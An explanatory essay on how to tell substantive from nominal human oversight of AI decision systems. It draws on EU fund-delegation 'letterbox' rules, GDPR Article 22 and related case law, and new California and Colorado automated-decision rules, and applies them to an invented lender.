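# Tests for whether human oversight of AI is substantive or merely nominal

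## Nominal control in finance and in the review of AI decisions

Many organisations let an AI system recommend whether to grant a loan, pay a benefit or interview a candidate, and have a person approve each recommendation before it takes effect, as a safeguard. This oversight is *substantive* when people can change the outcome, use their own judgement about when to do so, and catch errors as a result. It is *nominal* when it exists on paper but does not affect what the organisation decides. The two can look the same from outside because both produce a signed approval.

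Research on AI gives surprisingly little help in distinguishing substantive from nominal oversight. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on large language models. Human oversight came up often, but typically without details of who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule the system. Financial supervisors have more practice with a similar problem. They have to decide whether a firm that outsources work still controls it, so they look at how many staff the firm has kept, what those staff know, and whether they could dismiss the contractor. Some of these indicators may carry over to AI.

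### How a fund manager can delegate the investing

An investment fund pools money from many investors and buys assets with it. Often the fund has no staff and appoints an outside company to manage it. The European Union's *Directive 2011/61/EU* (2011) covers managers of "alternative" funds, roughly all funds other than standard retail funds, including hedge funds and private equity funds. Under the directive, an outside manager is a licensed legal person responsible for managing the fund. It may delegate some of its functions to run its business more efficiently, but it always remains responsible for them.

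Suppose a licensed manager in Dublin hires a firm in New York to pick shares for a fund. The New York firm is the *delegate*, the party that performs a task for which another party stays legally responsible. Its traders sell one holding and buy another, and nobody in Dublin chose either trade. The manager still has to answer to the investors if the trades break the law or the fund's own rules. Under the directive as the European Union has since amended it, neither this delegation nor any further delegation by the New York firm changes the manager's liability.

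There are good reasons to allow this delegation. A firm in New York may know small American companies far better than anyone in Dublin does, and *Directive (EU) 2024/927* (2024), which updated the rules, lists expertise in a particular market or asset class among the benefits. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 231/2013* (2012), which sets out the detailed rules, also allows cost saving as a reason. In return, the manager must be able to monitor the delegate and give it further instructions at any time, and to withdraw the work with immediate effect when investors' interests require it.

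A firm can have all of that in its contract but nobody on its staff who could do any of it. If the Dublin firm shrank to a couple of directors and a rented office, it would still hold a valid licence and still be liable. But the supervisor works through the licensed firm, so its questions and orders would go to Dublin, where nobody could explain the trades or tell whether New York had followed an instruction. Supervisors call a licensed firm a *letterbox entity* when it has delegated so much that it no longer manages what it is licensed to manage. EU law forbids fund managers to become letterbox entities, and Article 82 of the Commission's regulation lists situations in which they have.

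Brexit made the worry urgent because firms in the United Kingdom stood to lose the "passport", which lets a firm licensed in one EU country do business across the Union. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national supervisors, thought some might open an office in the EU and leave the real work in London. In its *General principles to support supervisory convergence* (May 2017), ESMA said that national supervisors should reject any licence application from a firm planning to do this. It wrote that firms can delegate "tasks or functions, but not responsibilities", and must always keep the ability to direct and control what they delegate. Two months later, in its *Opinion to support supervisory convergence in the area of investment management* (2017), ESMA added that an investment manager's own board must have the ultimate say over its business, even when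 the manager belongs to a larger corporate group.

A manager can delegate all of a fund's investing and still watch the delegate closely, or delegate a fifth of it and never check. Managers now have to report what percentage of each fund's assets they have delegated to others to invest, but the European Union cautioned that this figure alone is no evidence of whether the manager's oversight works.

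### Approving what an AI system recommends

Now consider an invented lender that uses an AI model to sort loan applications. These are the facts of a typical month:

- The model makes 24,000 recommendations, each one either to approve a loan or to refuse it.
- 3% of the recommendations (720) are wrong. The model recommends a loan that the lender should refuse, or a refusal where the lender should lend.
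- Six people check the recommendations. Each has 140 working hours a month for this task.
- They sign off every case, and in 2% of cases (480) they decide against the model.

Each of the six is a *reviewer*, the person who must approve, change or reject an AI system's recommendation in an individual case. An *override* is a reviewer's decision that departs from the recommendation, whether it corrects a mistake or introduces one. The *override rate* is the share of reviewed recommendations that reviewers override, so the lender's is 480 ÷ 24,000, or 2%. Organisations like this number because they can calculate it directly from their logs, but its meaning is less obvious. The law firm DLA Piper points out in *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) that a process with almost no overrides may have an excellent system or reviewers who rely on it too much.

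The second possibility is called *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It affects experts as well as novices. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes a 2023 experiment from the journal *Radiology*. The researchers gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to read, each with a score suggested by an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

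Office routine can have the same effect. DLA Piper notes that a reviewer who disagrees with the system may have to write more to justify it than one who agrees, and over thousands of cases that small imbalance can mean that a tool meant to advise ends up making the decisions. According to EDPS, if people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, whoever signs at the end. EDPS calls this "quasi-automation", a term from Wagner (2019). Supervisors in Dublin have a similar fear about funds that carry the licensed firm's name while another party makes the decisions.

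### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Laid side by side, the parts correspond like this:

| Role | Fund delegation | Review of AI decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers for the outcome | Licensed fund manager | Organisation that deploys the system |
| Does the work | Delegate | AI system |
| Watches the work from inside | The manager's directors and staff | Reviewers and their managers |
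| Checks from outside | Financial supervisor | Auditor |
| Suffers if control fails | Investors | People whose cases the system handles |
| Control in name only | Letterbox entity | Nominal oversight |

In both columns, the overseer also tends to know less than the party it oversees. The Dublin firm hired the New York firm for its knowledge of a market and then has to judge how well it uses that knowledge. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the industrial version in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which EDPS quotes at length. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to monitor whether it is working. ESMA expects the licensed fund manager to have enough technical knowledge to assess the quality of the delegate's service and request changes to it. It seems fair to expect something similar of the lender.

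The comparison is weaker for the delegate itself, because the New York firm is a legal person with its own duties. Under the European Commission's regulation, it must employ enough people with the right skills, and the people who run it must be of good repute. To pick investments, it normally needs its own authorisation and its own supervisor. So even when the Dublin firm's control is poor, the New York firm is still obliged to do the work properly. A credit model has no obligations. Its seller has some, and a careful buyer can write many more into the contract (DLA Piper suggests logs, documentation of known failure modes, and cooperation with supervisory authorities), but the seller did not consider any particular applicant's case.

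The manager in Dublin can also telephone the delegate in New York and ask why it sold. The contract must give the manager rights of information and inspection, and if the delegate refuses to cooperate with the supervisor, the law treats the delegation as an obstacle to effective supervision. The trader who answers may lie, but can lose their job for it. Some AI systems also produce reasons for their outputs. These reasons are useful, but they can make a bad recommendation more persuasive. In a 2021 experiment that EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients in written case descriptions. They chose significantly less accurately when they saw a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation.

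Fund managers may appoint an outside valuer to price the fund's assets. The manager stays liable to investors for the valuation, but under the directive the valuer is liable to the manager for losses its negligence causes, whatever their contract says. The valuer therefore has its own reason to take care. The lender cannot recover losses from its model, though it might recover something from the vendor, depending on the contract.

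The last big difference is speed. Except in computer-driven trading, people at a firm make decisions at a rate that other people can follow. A model can produce recommendations much faster than anyone can read the files, which puts pressure on reviewers to hurry. A model can also change abruptly. A delegate must disclose developments that could seriously affect its work, but Chaturvedi and colleagues observe that when a provider updates a language model, the system a regulator inspected may no longer be the one in use a week later.

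The overseers' jobs also differ. The Dublin manager sets the investment policy, monitors the results and replaces the delegate if necessary, but does not normally approve individual trades. The lender's reviewers sign every case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "real-time" oversight, where someone can stop or change a single output before it does harm, from "systemic" oversight, where people watch how the system behaves over many cases and retrain or redesign it. Delegation law mostly concerns something like systemic oversight, so a test from fund supervision may fit the managers who chose the lender's model, and could withdraw it, better than it fits the six reviewers who sign.

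### Capacity, exercise and effect

Evidence about oversight can bear on three separate claims. *Capacity* means people could have controlled the outcome because they had the authority, information, skill and time. *Exercise* means they used this power. *Effect* means that using it improved the results. An employment contract or a screen with an override button is evidence of capacity, and a log of overrides is evidence of exercise. Showing effect requires comparing the decisions with what would have happened without the reviewers.

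Poland's public employment service shows how capacity can exist only on paper. From 2014 to 2019, it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisors had the formal authority to change a classification, but EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. Capacity has to mean practical power. Crick (2026) argues in *Human rights in the loop* that an override provides little assurance if people do not understand it, their organisation discourages it, or they have no time to use it. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm but gives them no real means of doing so.

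In Australia's Robodebt scheme, many staff did not exercise the control they formally had. Between 2016 and 2019, the government compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, they had, at least in theory, both the power and the understanding to override the system, but management set targets for how many notices to issue, and many employees passed them through without proper review.

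Human oversight can be ineffective even when people are free to disagree with the AI. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments on hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals, some of whom received recommendations from either an AI system designed to reduce bias or one left unmodified. According to the EDPS summary, the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An auditor who only counted how often they disagreed with the system would have missed this.

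Writers on oversight do not always distinguish between capacity, exercise and effect. The EDPS defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" oversight as involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, so both definitions include effect. The measures in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) are easier to sort. Checking whether a job description mentions the power to override tests capacity, while override frequency measures exercise. The error-detection rate comes closest to measuring effect, although an organisation would also need to know how often its reviewers replace a correct recommendation with a wrong one.

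Fund supervision relies heavily on capacity. The manager must be "in a position to" monitor, instruct and withdraw, and a supervisor can check much of that without asking whether a particular instruction made investors better off. That omission is less serious in finance than it sounds, because a delegate who knows that the manager is competent and could end the contract has a reason to be careful even if the manager never uses that power. A credit model does not perform better because a reviewer can overrule it. Proof of capacity alone is therefore probably worth less in an audit of AI review than in the supervision of a fund manager.

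## The letterbox test in European fund law

Article 20 of the European Union's directive on fund managers bans letterbox entities in a single sentence. That gives a supervisor little to work with, so the directive left the details to the Commission. In Article 82 of its regulation, the European Commission describes four situations in which a manager has become a letterbox:

1. It no longer has the expertise and resources to supervise the delegated tasks effectively and manage the risks of delegating them.
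2. It no longer has the power to take key decisions that belong to senior management, or to perform senior management functions, particularly in carrying out the fund's general investment policy and strategies.
3. It has lost its contractual rights to question, inspect or instruct its delegates, or cannot use those rights in practice.
4. It has delegated investment management to an extent that exceeds what it does itself "by a substantial margin".

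Any one of these situations is enough to make a manager a letterbox. A manager with no competent staff fails even if its contract is excellent. A manager is a letterbox "at least" in these situations, so a supervisor may find others. The law firm Linklaters adds that the assessment applies to each fund separately, so a manager cannot offset a fund it neglects with others it runs well.

### Giving reasons for delegating

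A manager must notify its supervisor before a delegation takes effect and justify the whole structure with "objective reasons". Article 76 of the Commission's regulation requires a detailed description, explanation and evidence of these reasons. The criteria are better-organised business processes, cost saving, the delegate's expertise, and its access to global trading. The supervisor can ask for supporting documents.

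Most firms could probably meet this duty easily, since handing work to a larger specialist nearly always saves money or adds expertise. The duty is useful mainly because it creates a written claim that a supervisor can check later. If the manager in Dublin says it hired the New York firm for its knowledge of small American companies, and the fund then buys mostly European bonds, the reason no longer holds. But a firm can have excellent reasons for handing over work and then ignore how that work is done.

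Article 75 therefore adds continuing duties. The manager must have methods for reviewing the delegate's services, act if the delegate cannot do the job properly, and keep the expertise and resources to supervise it "at all times".

### Expertise and resources

The first situation concerns whether a firm has people who can supervise the investing it delegates, even if they are not as good at it as the delegate. A regulator can start with what the firm must disclose when it applies for a licence. The European Union's 2024 amending directive, usually called AIFMD II, expanded this list, which now covers the seniority of the people who run the business, whom they report to inside and outside the firm, and how much time each of them gives to each responsibility. The applicant must also describe the staff and systems it will use to monitor delegates. AIFMD II also sets a minimum number of full-time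 people, but a firm can meet that minimum with people who do very little.

Suppose the Dublin firm hires a respected former trader as head of oversight. If the trader spends each month filing reports that the New York delegate writes about its own performance, the firm has gained expertise but still has no independent view of the delegate. A supervisor who looked only at the trader's CV would miss this.

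Records of the manager's periodic checks on the delegate are better evidence, especially if they list the problems found. But twelve reviews that found no problems could mean that the delegate was careful or that the reviewer missed things. A low override rate is ambiguous in the same way.

### Power over key decisions

The second situation arises when the delegate has power over the manager that is meant to oversee it. In its rules on conflicts of interest, the Commission tells supervisors to consider how far a delegate controls the manager or can influence its actions, if the two belong to the same group or have other contractual ties.

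This can happen without any common ownership. An investment firm may have an idea for a fund but no licence to manage one in the EU. It finds a licensed manager to host the fund, and the manager appoints the firm as its delegate. The delegate brought in the business, so the manager has a commercial reason not to upset it. Britain's Woodford fund, which was named after the delegate's founder, had a similar structure. Under AIFMD II, a manager that hosts a fund for its delegate in this way must give its supervisor detailed explanations and evidence of how it deals with the conflicts of interest.

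A board can also keep all its legal powers and never use them. Suppose New York drafts the fund's investment policy and every change to it, and the Dublin board approves each draft at its quarterly meeting, with the minutes recording a decision every time. Article 82 refers to the *power* to take decisions, and a board that always agrees still has that power, so the firm may well satisfy the article's wording. To find out whether the board uses its power, a supervisor would have to look for drafts that the board sent back or papers that somebody in Dublin wrote.

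The second situation can apply to firms that do a lot of the work themselves. Linklaters points out that a manager could be a letterbox even if it has kept both core functions, portfolio management (choosing the investments) and risk management (measuring and limiting what the fund could lose). It might do all the daily work while someone else makes its key decisions.

### Rights against the delegate

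For the third situation, a supervisor can start by reading the contract to check that it gives the manager the required rights against the delegate. If the delegate wants to pass work to another firm, the manager must consent in writing, and a general consent given in advance does not count. Without this rule, a manager in Dublin could keep all its rights against a New York firm that no longer does the work.

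It is harder to tell when rights have become impossible to use "in practice". The trading records might be in a system that nobody in Dublin can open, or the manager might have nobody who understands them. A right to end the contract is also of little use if the manager has nobody else to do the work, which is why the Commission requires continuity plans.

A manager could get around this rule by signing a contract that gives it every required right and then never using those rights. Disuse does not prove a breach, however, because a right that nobody has used for five years may still be usable. A supervisor could check by asking the manager to use the right while the supervisor watches, for instance by getting last Tuesday's trades from New York with the reasons for them. This test would be easy to run and difficult to fake at short notice.

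### Delegation "by a substantial margin"

The law firm Katten calls the first three situations "fairly straightforward" to apply and the fourth more complex and dependent on judgement. The first three seem less straightforward than that, but the fourth has a separate problem because it requires comparing two amounts of work.

The quantitative part is the amount of assets that delegates manage. The supervisor must also consider qualitative criteria for the whole structure:

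- the types of assets, and how much the delegated ones matter to the fund's risk and return
- how much the delegated assets matter to the fund's investment goals
- the spread of the investments across countries and sectors
- the fund's risk profile
- its investment strategies
- the types of tasks delegated, compared with those the manager has kept
- who the delegates and sub-delegates are, where they operate, and whether they belong to the manager's own corporate group

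The criteria matter because the share of assets a firm manages is a poor measure of its control over the fund. Suppose the Dublin firm itself manages 80% of a fund, all of it in short-term government bonds, and managers in New York invest the other 20% in risky small companies. The bonds' prices hardly move, so the New York managers' choices determine most of what investors gain or lose.

The Commission did not say how large a margin has to be before it is "substantial", and there is no common unit for comparing risk management with choosing shares. Katten quotes an explanatory memorandum in which the Commission said that a manager must keep the decision-making and perform at least functions relating to "either risk or portfolio management". On that reading, the manager in Dublin could leave every investment choice to New York as long as it managed the risk itself. But a supervisor who counted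 staff or trades could conclude that New York did far more than Dublin under the same arrangement.

The rule mattered commercially because heavy delegation was common before the directive, and Katten warned that firms would have to re-examine those structures. The rule also fits poorly with Article 76, because a manager that delegates to someone who knows the market better, or who can trade around the world, has a reason to delegate most of the investing.

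### How the UK regulator reads the test

The United Kingdom kept the Commission's four situations in its law after Brexit. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises fund managers there, gives its interpretation in *PERG 16.3 Managing an AIF*.

It is difficult to say how the law should treat a firm that fails the test, because under Article 82 a letterbox no longer counts as the fund's manager. Katten read this literally and concluded that an EU manager that delegated too much to an offshore firm would stop functioning as an EU-regulated manager. On that reading, a firm could escape the rules by delegating too much. The FCA considers that a letterbox manager still carries on the regulated activity of managing a fund, partly because it would otherwise fall outside regulation.

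The FCA also thinks that a letterbox manager's delegate may itself be managing the fund, and so may need authorisation. This is likely if the manager has delegated everything to one firm. If the manager has divided the work among several firms, perhaps none of them is managing the fund.

Where the detailed European-derived rules apply to the manager, the FCA uses Article 82 to decide whether it is a letterbox. In other cases, such as an overseas manager that delegates to a British firm, the FCA takes a broader anti-avoidance approach and does not necessarily require proof of every condition. It considers how important the manager's own tasks are, taking particular account of the manager's right and ability to exercise control and "the degree to which these rights are exercised".

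The board that approves every draft would fail the test because of those last words. They add evidence that the manager has used its powers, whereas Article 82 mostly concerns whether it is able to use them. The FCA does not say how much use is enough, and a figure would be hard to set because a good delegate may need very few instructions.

The British rules are due to change. In *The UK AIFM Regime*, a consultation published in July 2026, the FCA proposed moving appropriate parts of the Commission's regulation into its own rulebook. It aims to publish final rules in 2027 and bring them into force in 2028. According to a summary by AIMA, a trade association for alternative investment managers, the proposals simplify the requirements for delegating less central functions but keep the ban on letterboxes.

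### What AIFMD II changed

AIFMD II did not cap delegation. Macfarlanes, in *AIFMD II final compromise text published*, reports that legislators removed provisions on substance from the final version of Article 20 and left the Commission its power to define a letterbox. The fund industry had worried about the future of delegation since the Brexit vote. Shaw (2026), in *AIFMD II and third country delegation*, calls the changes "relatively minor".

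The main change was to what supervisors get to know. For each fund, besides the share of assets that delegates invest, managers will have to report:

- the staff they employ to do portfolio or risk management themselves, in full-time equivalents (one unit is one person working full time)
- the staff they employ to monitor delegates, counted the same way
- the number and dates of their periodic reviews of delegates, the problems they found, and what they will do about them by when

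The first two items are useful because they are separate. A single total would not show, for example, that only one of a firm's forty employees monitors the delegates.

AIFMD II also extended the letterbox ban to additional services that managers can offer, such as administering financial benchmarks. The manager must now ensure that delegated work complies with the directive whatever the delegate's location or regulatory status. It is less clear how far the directive applies to the delegates themselves. ESMA's *Application of the delegation requirements foreseen under Article 1(9)(b) AIFMD II* (2025) records this question, which ESMA forwarded without answering.

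Member states had to put AIFMD II into national law by 16 April 2026, but the detailed rules will come later. Norman, Reeves and colleagues (2026) note in *AIFMD II Roundup* that the Commission has postponed measures it considers non-essential until after 1 October 2027, and warn that countries could apply the directive inconsistently in the meantime. Simmons & Simmons' *AIFMD 2.0 Overview note Authorisation of AIFMs and Delegation* (2025) says that Article 82 needs an update to cover the additional services.

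The legal blog Regulation Tomorrow told firms in April that their governance and registers of delegates should already comply, but that the new reporting duties would not apply until April 2027. A&O Shearman's *ESMA final report on integrated collection of funds' data under AIFMD II* explains that ESMA plans to finish the technical standards for those reports by the same month and phase in the new template afterwards. ESMA's study of how managers delegate, and whether they comply, is not due until April 2029. Supervisors do not yet know how well these reporting measures distinguish good managers from letterboxes, which is a reason for caution in borrowing them for AI.

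### "Empty shells" in banking

Bank supervisors have a similar rule. In July 2025, the European Banking Authority (EBA 2025) opened a consultation on draft guidelines for managing third-party risk, which revise its 2019 guidelines on outsourcing. TLT's *Overview of new proposed draft EBA guidelines*, a law firm summary, says that firms remain fully responsible for what they outsource and that their use of third parties must not result in "empty shell" institutions lacking substance. This phrase concerns what the institution still has and, unlike the fund rule, sets no ratio between the work handed over and the work kept.

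In February 2026, DLA Piper (2026) expected the final version by April, though it might be delayed, and firms would then probably have two years to update their contracts. The draft would cover some non-bank lenders but leaves out information and communication technology, which comes under a separate EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act. A credit model bought from a software company would probably come under that Act, although respondents to the consultation asked the EBA to clarify the boundary between the two.

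### Applying the four situations to the lender

The first situation applies almost unchanged to the invented lender. An auditor would ask whether the six reviewers know enough about credit to recognise a bad recommendation, and whether their 840 working hours a month are enough for 24,000 cases. The auditor should also ask who supervises the model as a whole. Someone at the lender should be able to estimate how many recommendations are wrong and say which kinds of applicant the errors affect. If only the vendor could do this, the lender would lack the expertise to supervise its delegate.

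In the second situation, the key decisions are about lending policy, such as the point at which the model switches from recommending a loan to recommending a refusal. If the vendor chose that point, and the lender's management cannot change it or does not know where it is, then the vendor is setting the lender's policy. Six diligent reviewers would not fix that, because they would be checking individual cases against a policy that nobody at the lender had decided on.

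When the third situation is applied to AI, the lender's contractual rights are against the vendor, and an instruction to the model means a change to its settings or a rule that sends certain cases to a person. The words "impossible in practice" fit AI review particularly well, as with the Polish employment advisors whose managers banned overrides. An auditor could ask a reviewer to reverse a recommendation and then check whether the applicant receives the new decision.

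The fourth situation does not transfer. The lender bought the model to do most of the work, and the model makes a recommendation in every case. Reviewers depart from 480 recommendations, so 98% of decisions follow the model. If reviewers instead corrected all 720 wrong recommendations and left every correct one alone, 97% of decisions would still follow the model. The lender would fail in both cases under any ordinary meaning of "substantial margin", even though its reviewers catch every mistake in the second. This problem gets worse as the model improves, because good reviewers have less to change.

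Some of the qualitative criteria can be used without the ratio. An auditor can ask which tasks the lender has kept, and whether the cases it leaves almost entirely to the model are the ones where a mistake would do the most harm. Linklaters' point about separate funds also applies, because a lender that reviews mortgages carefully may still have little control over its small consumer loans.

The share of work that is automated may matter in itself, because there may be decisions that a machine should not mostly make, however good the supervision. That concern is about whether to delegate at all, and the duty to give reasons in Article 76 is a better guide for addressing it. A similar duty could require the lender to explain, with evidence, why it uses the model for each type of loan. If the reason is cost, the lender should also have to show that the saving does not depend on reviewers having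 too little time to check the recommendations.

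## Legal tests for human involvement in automated decisions

The letterbox rules apply to a whole firm or fund, whereas data protection law more often tests whether a person was meaningfully involved in a single decision. Under most of these laws, a decision with only nominal human involvement counts as automated, which gives the person it affects rights such as an explanation or a human review. Meaningful involvement frees the organisation from some or all of the duties that come with automated decisions. Organisations therefore have a reason to describe their reviewers as more active than they are.

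### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The usual example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

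Europe's data protection authorities said in guidelines first adopted in 2017 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". This rules out a literal reading of "solely", under which having an employee click a button would be enough to escape the article. An employee who routinely applies automatically generated profiles, with no actual influence on the result, does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Under the guidelines, organisations should also record the degree of human involvement in their data protection impact assessment, which they normally have to write before they start using the system.

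The Dutch data protection authority's 2025 guidance groups its questions under the headings of people, technology and design, process, and governance. An organisation could do well on people, with trained and confident reviewers, and still fall short because the reviewers' screen hides the applicant's file or their manager sets a daily quota.

### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always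 led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

The Court was worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, which would not have made a decision, or a useful one from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Like the FCA's view that a letterbox manager's delegate may itself be managing the fund, the Court's solution can place responsibility on the party that does the work.

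The Court did not say how much reliance counts as "strong". A bank that follows the score in nearly every case might be copying it, or might have checked each file and found that the score was usually right.

### What Uber could not show

The Amsterdam courts have considered what an organisation must show when it claims that people made a decision. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers whom it accused of fraud, and the drivers argued that software had in effect dismissed them. Uber replied that a specialist team had investigated. The district court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Court of Appeal found that Uber had failed to show that human involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained, for example, what qualifications or knowledge the staff had. Later that year, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply fully with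 an order to explain its decisions.

The drivers could hardly have proved what happened inside Uber's risk team, because Uber held the records. The GDPR already makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply with its principles. The ruling shows that a company may therefore lose if it has a human review team but cannot describe what the team did.

### The UK's criteria

The United Kingdom rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, has explained how it reads these words in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026). It expects the person involved to:

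- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The person has to do this for every decision. Spot checks are not enough because the unchecked cases have no human involvement. The review must also come before the decision takes effect, so people who designed the system or only type in the data do not count. The ICO adds that organisations should record how the person was involved.

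In one of the ICO's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags that an employee has been late several times, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, which is a surprisingly easy standard to meet. The standard seems right for lateness, which anyone can check against the times on the screen. A credit model's prediction is harder to check because no fact on the screen would confirm it, and the ICO warns that complex profiling is hard for reviewers to explain or challenge.

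The reform also changed what happens to an organisation that fails the test. Under the old article, it needed one of the three exceptions. It may now make automated decisions more freely, but it must give people certain safeguards and meet tighter conditions for sensitive data such as health information. This probably reduces the temptation to invent human involvement, since an organisation that admits a process is automated now faces fewer restrictions.

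### Recruiters who only looked at the high scores

The ICO has also examined how employers use automated recruitment tools. Many of these tools give each candidate a "fit" score based on their written answers or skills tests. In *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its report, the ICO says that most employers thought they were using the scores to support human decisions. Their hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand. The ICO concluded from the evidence it saw that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

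The ICO often saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In its case study, a tool marks candidates green, amber or red. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The rejections of red candidates are solely automated decisions, even though the manager formally makes them.

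So one hiring round can contain both kinds of decision. The manager gives real consideration to the successful candidate but none to the people who most need someone to catch a mistake. An auditor who interviewed the manager about a few recent hires would get the wrong impression. At the invented lender, the auditor would need to look separately at the applicants the model recommended refusing, especially those with the lowest scores.

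The ICO gave employers a choice between adding meaningful involvement for every candidate and accepting that the process is automated, with the safeguards that follow. Some employers may already be open about automation. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK HR and recruitment professionals by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. The ICO's findings are good evidence that many managers did not exercise their control, but they do not show how many of the rejected candidates an attentive manager would have kept.

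### California's three conditions

California's rules on automated decision-making technology take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but only when a business uses a system's output to make a significant decision without "human involvement". *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it alongside any "other relevant information", and has the power to change the decision based on that analysis.

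A business that meets all three is outside the rules. One that does not must tell people about the system before using it and generally offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to someone who can overturn the decision.

California's knowledge condition seems to directly require only that a reviewer understand the system's output and how it is used. A reviewer at the lender might know exactly what a score of 620 means and which scores lead to a refusal, without knowing how to judge whether a self-employed applicant can repay a loan. The reviewer would need that skill to make much use of the "other relevant information", but a business could dispute this.

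### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act also takes effect on 1 January 2027, and it covers far more. It applies when a system's output "materially influences" an important decision about someone, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A tool can therefore be covered even if a person makes every decision. In August, the Colorado Department of Law asked for comments on two definitions of a trivial ("de minimis") factor (*Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, 2026). The first counted a factor as trivial only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". The second, which is easier on businesses, counted anything that was not a substantial factor as trivial. The department chose the second for its next draft.

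The state's attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), a recruitment specialist, quotes the adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. Under Rule 6.2, Colorado presumes that a score, ranking or recommendation about a person materially influenced the decision if the organisation reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". The organisation can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided:

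- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the system's output
- had "the time reasonably necessary" to do so
- had the authority to conduct their own review
- had the subject-matter expertise to do it.

Evidence that the organisation made a decision inconsistent with the output also counts, which gives it a motive to stage some disagreement.

In Rule 6.3's example, a hiring manager reads each candidate's work samples, interviews them, and also sees an AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. If the manager only hires the person at the top of the ranking, the employer has no evidence to rebut the presumption.

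At the invented lender, reviewers see the model's recommendation in all 24,000 cases, so the presumption would apply to every one. The lender would need to show what else its six reviewers looked at and that they had reasonable time to do so. It might avoid the presumption by having reviewers record their own decision before they see the recommendation. One of the two August standards listed an independent judgment recorded in advance as evidence for rebuttal, and it is hard to think of better evidence, since people cannot defer to a recommendation they have not seen. But reviewers would then have to assess every application from the beginning, which the lender bought the model to avoid.

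If the tool is covered, a rejected applicant must get a disclosure within 30 days explaining the tool's part in the decision. An applicant who asks for a human review must get confirmation within 10 days and a completed review within 45 days, and AI "may not assist" with it. This second review has a kind of independence that the first lacks, but only applicants who ask for it get one.

Nobody can enforce any of this yet, because Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging the law in federal court. *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that xAI, the US Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked the court to suspend deadlines in the case. The court's order of 27 April prohibits enforcement until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, and protects conduct up to then from penalties. The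 order concerned an earlier version of the law, but *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*, by the law firm Proskauer, quotes wording that sets xAI's deadline at 28 days after final adoption of rules for that law or any replacement. Counting from 19 November, the deadline would be 17 December 2026, but it could be later because Staney describes the rules as adopted but not yet final. Once enforcement starts, only the attorney general can bring a case, and organisations will have 60 days to fix a violation.

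### The argument over the presumption

The October draft presumed influence only when the output was also "consistent with the outcome" of the decision. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that this confuses correlation with causation. The presumption would apply even when a trained reviewer reached the same conclusion as the tool for independent reasons. Crenshaw argued that the rule would therefore penalise tools for being accurate, and that it would remove the incentive to have a person review decisions, since the state would presume the tool's influence anyway.

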